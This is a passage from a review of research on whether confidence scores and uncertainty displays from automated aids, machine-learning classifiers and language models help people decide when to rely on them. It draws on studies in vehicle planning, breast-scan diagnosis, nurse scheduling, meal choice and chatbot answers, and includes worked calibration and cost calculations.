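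The odds help to explain this. An operator who finds a wrong sum on the graph and works out that correcting it reverses the recommendation has conclusive evidence for Plan B. One who has checked every symbol and found no mistake has conclusive evidence for Plan A. The label should not change either operator's decision. It matters for the decision when the check is incomplete, which happens less often with a clearer graph.

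A label could still help operators decide where to check, because a "somewhat confident" recommendation was four times as likely to be wrong as a "highly confident" one. But students had little reason to ration their effort. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission, needed only about 11 on average, and could not carry unused time over to another mission.

Students spent about 1.4 seconds longer on low-confidence missions when given less detail, and 2.0 seconds longer when given more. These figures assume that *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* swaps two entries in its table of decision times, since switching them back would make the table agree with the paper's averages. Students may have used the extra time to read the graph, or they may have been hesitating, but it did not make them significantly better at judging the advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*,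 prompting people to check carefully did not help either.

### Why the icing study found a benefit

The icing study by McGuirl and Sarter did find a benefit, most likely because its low-confidence advice was usually wrong. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, compared with 25% for low-confidence advice.

The table compares the value of confidence information in the two studies. It assumes two options, equal numbers of high- and low-confidence cases, and equally serious errors. In the last two rows, the operator also has evidence as good as the students had in practice and uses it ideally.

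| How the operator decides | Vehicle labels (90% and 60%) | Icing confidence (89% and 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75.0% | 57.0% |
| Uses confidence alone | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| Uses own evidence, without confidence | 86.5% | 83.3% |
| Uses own evidence and confidence | 88.1% | 89.3% |

Confidence alone adds 25 percentage points in the icing study and nothing in the vehicle experiment. When the operator has other evidence, confidence adds 6.0 points in the icing study and 1.6 in the vehicle experiment.

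A designer who knew that low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time could improve it, when there are two options, by having the aid recommend the other one with 75% confidence. An operator who accepted everything would then be right 82% of the time without looking at the confidence display. If an aid always recommends the likelier of two options and its confidence is calibrated, that confidence never falls below 50%, so it cannot by itself justify rejecting the advice when errors are equally serious. The icing study is good evidence that confidence information can protect operators from an aid that gives advice likely to be wrong, but weaker evidence that it would help as much when the aid already recommends the likelier option.

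The vehicle experiment's paper also points to this difference in reliability, but nobody has tested it by changing only the reliability of each label. The icing study also differed in using instructor pilots and a continually updated graph, and its pilots could sometimes reverse a response that was not working.

The ship experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* suggests another reason why showing confidence may add nothing. Across both groups, students followed the aid on 81% of the easiest problems, 73% of the moderate ones and 64% of the hardest. The aid's confidence fell in the same order, but half the students could not see it. If people can already recognise difficult cases, or learn from feedback that the aid often fails on them, a confidence figure may give them little new information.

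### What a stronger test would change

The participants in the vehicle experiment were novices doing one task, and the two confidence labels appeared equally often. Experienced operators might have better evidence of their own, and a rare low-confidence label might attract more attention than one that appears on half of all missions. The labels were calibrated by design, but a real aid's confidence may not be. Varying these conditions would show how far the result applies, but other changes would give the labels a better chance to help.

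One change would be to penalize accepting a bad plan three times as heavily as rejecting a good one. The operator should then accept a plan only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, a threshold between the 60% and 90% labels. In 100 missions, an operator would lose 3 × 25 = 75 points by accepting every plan, and also 75 by rejecting every plan. An operator who accepted only the "highly confident" advice would lose 30 points for the good plans rejected and 3 × 5 = 15 for the bad ones accepted, or 45 in total. The same labels would therefore reduce the loss by 40%, even for an operator with no other evidence.

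Giving participants a second task would test whether they can use the labels to choose what to check. The researchers suggest this because the experiments in which graded alarms improved performance also gave participants another task. Suppose a full check reveals every wrong recommendation, but the operator has time to check only half of the missions and accepts the advice on the rest. In 100 missions with 25 wrong recommendations, checking 50 at random would catch 12.5 of the errors on average, for 87.5 correct decisions. Checking the 50 marked "somewhat confident" would catch 20, for 95 correct decisions. The gain of 7.5 points is nearly five times what the labels could have added in the original experiment.

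Detecting the smaller gain would take many more participants. With the same task and spread of scores, the experiment would need about 370 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain from using the labels perfectly, and more if students used them imperfectly. Having each student work both with and without labels would probably reduce that number considerably, because it would remove much of the variation between students.

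## Confidence scores from machine-learning models in medicine and staff scheduling

Unlike the vehicle aid, whose labels the experimenters assigned, a machine-learning model has to calculate a confidence score for each new case, and that score can be badly wrong.

### Where the score comes from

A model that classifies images gives each possible answer a raw score, s. A formula called the softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

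share of an answer = e^s / (the sum of e^s over all answers)

Suppose a model that reads breast scans scores "benign tumour" at 3.5, "malignant tumour" at 1.0 and "healthy" at 0. Raising e to the power of each score gives 33.1, 2.7 and 1. These are 90%, 7% and 3% of their total, so the clinician sees "benign, 90%".

The shares look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't ensure that answers with a 90% share are right nine times in ten. Training adjusts the model to raise the share of the correct answer on the training images. A large model can learn those images almost perfectly, and further training then mostly pushes the shares closer to 100%. The model makes more mistakes on new images, but its shares often stay almost as high.

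### Calibration error and recalibration

Checking whether a score is calibrated requires comparing it with results. If a model gives 100 cases a confidence score of 90% and gets 75 of them right, the score is 15 percentage points too high. A sample of 100 is enough to show that 90% is too high, but the model's true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 66% to 83%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, summarise such gaps with the expected calibration error. It groups cases by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of cases:

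ECE = Σ (cases in group / all cases) × |confidence − accuracy|

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 100 | 66 | 6 points too low |
| Both groups | 200 | 141 | 10.5 points on average |

The two gaps do not cancel out, because the measure ignores their direction.

Recalibration corrects the scores using cases that have known answers and were not used in training. The simplest method here is to relabel 90% as 75% and 60% as 66%. Another method, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant before applying the softmax. With a constant of 1.63, the shares for the breast scan become 75%, 16% and 9%.

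An operator who should act only on advice that is at least 80% likely to be right would have accepted the cases marked 90%, and with the new figures has reason to check them. But "benign" is still the model's first choice, 141 of the 200 answers are still right, and the model is no better at ranking its answers from most to least reliable.

Recalibration also cannot make the score trustworthy on unfamiliar cases. Suppose 80 of the 100 cases marked 90% came from the type of scanner used in training, and the model got 68 of them right (85%). The other 20 came from a new type, and the model got seven right (35%). The corrected label of 75% is accurate for the 100 cases together but not for either type of scanner. In a hospital with only the new type, it would be 40 points too high. The shares for the three answers still add up to 100% even if a scan shows something that is not among them.

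Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, distinguish uncertainty caused by gaps in what a model has learned from uncertainty caused by variation in the data, which no amount of training would remove. One way to estimate the first kind is to train several models and see how much their answers differ. Strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar case, although the models can also agree on a wrong answer.

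### Confidence or an explanation?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) is an early comparison of confidence scores and explanations. In the first experiment, 72 online workers predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. They then chose between their own prediction and a model's. Some saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

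Each participant judged 40 people, eight from each of five confidence ranges between 50% and 100%. Participants who saw the model's confidence scores adopted its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see the scores relied on the model about equally at every level. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

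This better-calibrated trust did not improve accuracy. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence range. When a low confidence score led participants to keep their own answer, that answer was no better than the model's doubtful prediction. When confidence was high, they usually agreed with the model already, so they had few mistakes of their own to correct.

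Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would help more if the person had information that the model lacked. They told half the participants that the model had no information about marital status, but this made no significant difference. The test was weak because the model was almost as accurate without marital status as with it (83% against 84%). Participants had also received statistics from the model's training data, so their information overlapped heavily with the model's.

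In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The chart did not help them tell strong predictions from weak ones or improve their accuracy. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm, because it compared only nine people with groups of nine from the first experiment.

Later studies point to a similar limit on explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and adding explanations did not raise it further. The experimenters had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced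 whether people believed it, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its advice. An operator who has seen an aid fail may therefore discount a high score even if it is calibrated.

### Clinicians reading breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores on 28 US clinicians. About 60% were radiologists, 18% were oncologists and the rest were other professionals in breast cancer care. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with a model that was right 81% of the time. Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each.

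| Stage | What the clinician saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | The image only |
| 2 | The image and the model's diagnosis |
| 3 | The same, with a probability for each of the three diagnoses |
| 4 | The same, with the suspected tumour highlighted |
| 5 | The same, with high- and low-confidence areas of the highlighted region |

The clinicians rated their agreement with each suggestion and their trust in the system on five-point scales, and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed. For the analysis, the researchers counted a suggestion as low confidence if its highest probability was under 90%. They compared high- and low-confidence suggestions with those from stage 2, which had no probabilities.

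Low confidence reduced agreement by 0.19 points and trust by 0.16, and the estimates imply that diagnosis took about 50% longer. High confidence had no significant effect on any of these measures, although the paper's summary reports a substantial rise in trust.

Rezaeian and colleagues think that low scores made the clinicians more cautious. But the scores came from the model, so the low ones may have gone to difficult images, and the clinicians may have hesitated over those anyway, as may have happened in the ship experiment. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations because nobody saw the same images without the scores. The stage without probabilities always came first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison.

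The experiment leaves the effect on diagnostic accuracy unclear. The paper concludes that high confidence lowered accuracy slightly because clinicians relied on the model too much, but its figures are hard to reconcile. It reports a fall of 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). For both to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about 30 times as precise as the second. Swapping either the two falls or the two p-values would make the estimates about equally precise. If the falls are reversed in the paper, high confidence reduced accuracy, whereas if the p-values are reversed, low confidence reduced it, as would be expected if the low-confidence images were harder to diagnose.

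The reported results also do not separate the model's correct and wrong suggestions, so they cannot show whether the extra caution caught mistakes. With the added detail, clinicians reported more stress in stage 4 than in stage 2, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, though their mental demand did not change significantly.

### Forecasts for nurse schedules

Hospital wards usually plan shifts four to ten weeks ahead, before anyone knows how many patients will need care or how many nurses will be ill. Rollwagen and colleagues built an aid that forecasts both for the next 30 days. They tested it with 16 staff at one hospital, of whom 12 were ward managers or their assistants and four were registered nurses. Each person used three designs:

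- The first showed each forecast as a line.
- The second added a shaded band around the line, which stood for the range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. A wider band meant a less certain forecast, and a note explained this.
- The third added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

Participants picked out days that met certain conditions, such as days when the schedule needed changing. The table shows their average scores, out of a maximum of 1. Scores fall when people pick wrong days or miss right ones.

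| | Line | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days needing action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Lowest care demand | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Highest staff absence | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Least certain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Most certain demand forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The staff could read the forecasts but not their uncertainty. Even after reading the note, many looked for the day when the uncertainty band was highest or lowest instead of widest or narrowest. They were significantly less confident in their decisions with the band than without it. Adding the past forecasts did not significantly raise their confidence, and the small rise may have come from practice, because they always used that design last.

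Lower confidence can be appropriate, because a planner who learns that a forecast is doubtful should feel less sure about acting on it. However, these participants often misread the band, so confusion probably explains at least part of the drop in confidence.

The researchers found no significant link between people's confidence and their scores on the first three questions in the table. With 16 participants, this is only weak evidence that no link existed, and the estimate is compatible with a strong negative relationship or a modest positive one. The scores also measured how well people read a chart, so confidence could still be related to whether they produced better schedules.

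Some participants who understood the band did not know what to do with it. One planner's answer was to schedule spare staff when the absence forecast was uncertain. The cost rule for alarms can be extended to calculate how many. Suppose the forecast is that a shift will need eight nurses, and being one nurse short is four times as bad as having one too many. The planner should then choose a staffing level that demand will exceed only one time in five. If the band runs from seven to nine nurses and errors follow a normal curve, that level is about 0.4 nurses above the forecast. If the band runs from four to twelve, the level is about 1.7 above. A display could show the recommended reserve so that the planner does not have to calculate it from the band's width.

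The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, so the study does not test whether a real model's uncertainty is accurate. Results might differ in other wards or with a format other than bands.

In a second task, the staff accepted or declined six suggested changes to a shift plan, with and without a short reason for each change. They accepted about the same number either way (4.5 and 4.4). Eye tracking showed that with reasons they spent a larger share of their time on the advice, while the share spent on the plan itself fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and replaced some of their own checking.

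### Six features for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared showing an aid's confidence with adding other features to its advice. They asked 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes which of two pictured meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and then with one added feature. Eighteen people tested each feature.

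Before any feature appeared, seeing the AI's choice raised people's accuracy from about 65% to 68%. Accepting it every time would have raised their accuracy to 77.5%, the share of the 2,160 decisions that the AI got right. People were no more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it would correct their mistake (42%) than when it would replace a right answer with a wrong one (46%).

The next table gives the evidence that each feature changed accuracy.

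| Added feature | p-value |
|---|---|
| The AI's confidence and an estimate of the user's chance of being right | 0.004 |
| A chart of the AI's and the user's past results | 0.092 |
| Questions prompting the user to think about the meals | 0.302 |
| The user enters a confidence level for both the AI and themselves | 0.674 |
| A written reason, or labels on the foods in the pictures | 0.018 for one and 0.673 for the other |

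The paper contradicts itself about the last row. Its summary and discussion attribute a significant improvement to written reasons, but its results section attributes it to the labelled pictures. Prompts to reflect, either by answering questions or by entering confidence levels, did not significantly improve accuracy. Each p-value comes from a separate test on 18 people, so the table does not show that confidence worked better than the other features.

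For the confidence display, a language model estimated the user's chance of being right. It received the correct answer, which no real aid could have, as well as the user's earlier choices and the nutritional values of the new meals. If someone usually picked the meal with fewer calories and the other meal was correct this time, the display might give that person a 30% chance of being right, which is a strong hint to change their answer. Leaked answers may therefore have contributed to the improvement, along with the AI's confidence.

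### How language models state confidence

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, write an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list, so one response can mix well-supported statements with guesses. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a model's confidence: using the probability the model gave each word it chose, asking the model how sure it is, and comparing several of its answers to the same question.

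Word probabilities are easy to misinterpret. A model builds long words from pieces, and Villavicencio and colleagues combined the pieces by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. If three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the word gets about 0.71, and the display marks it as 29% uncertain. This figure measures uncertainty about which word comes next, not about whether the statement is true. A true statement may be marked as uncertain because "doctor" and "physician" were equally likely, while every word in a false statement can have a probability close to 1.

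Asking a language model how confident it is has different problems. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. In situations that called for doubt, the model studied in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% of the time when it used a numerical scale. Its numerical answers were much less informative than its verbal ones, even though numbers look more precise.

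The wording of the request can also change the score. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent requests for confidence in the same answer produced scores on opposite sides of a cut-off. Comparing repeated answers is only a partial solution, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The paper recommends checking low-confidence answers, but not treating high confidence as proof that an answer is true.

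*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes research in which answers hedged in words reduced users' confidence and acceptance but did not improve their accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### What users think a language model knows

Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, all much weaker than current models. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence score. For multiple-choice questions, that score was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For short answers, the researchers asked the model whether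 its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

The table shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People reading its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
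| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers began each explanation with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", assigned regardless of the model's confidence. They then simulated a model that reports its confidence accurately by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this selection, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

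However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, participants followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, theirs was right in 33% of cases and the model's in 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one, which was also the problem in the census experiment. A user who can look up the answer or ask an expert might benefit more.

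*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that people rated their confidence in their own decisions higher when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 out of 7) than when it was low (5.6). Whether the AI's advice was right made a smaller difference (5.8 against 5.7), and the type of explanation made no difference.

### Marking doubtful steps and words

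Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether users do better when they can look things up and see which parts of an answer are uncertain. In their experiment, 192 people without medical jobs each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on four of them. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. All four groups could follow links or search the web.

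The first three columns below give the study's estimates, and the approximate values of d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 48% | 66% | 0.90 | −0.49 |
| One score | 77% | 45% | 62% | 0.60 | −0.43 |
| Score for each step | 82% | 48% | 65% | 0.87 | −0.48 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 43% | 65% | 1.02 | −0.69 |

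No display significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. The differences in accuracy have a margin of error of roughly seven points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Shaded words made people significantly more likely to agree with the model. The estimates suggest that they accepted more of both its correct and its wrong advice, although the displays did not differ significantly in how much agreement depended on whether the model was right.

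The researchers deliberately left the model's scores unadjusted, including high confidence in some wrong answers. Their result therefore applies to scores like those chatbots can easily produce, and better-calibrated scores might help more.

Participants who saw the diagram of steps also checked the advice less. They clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web less often (25% against 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside sources. That saves effort when the scores are right, but if the model gives a false step a high score, the diagram gives the user no reason to look it up.
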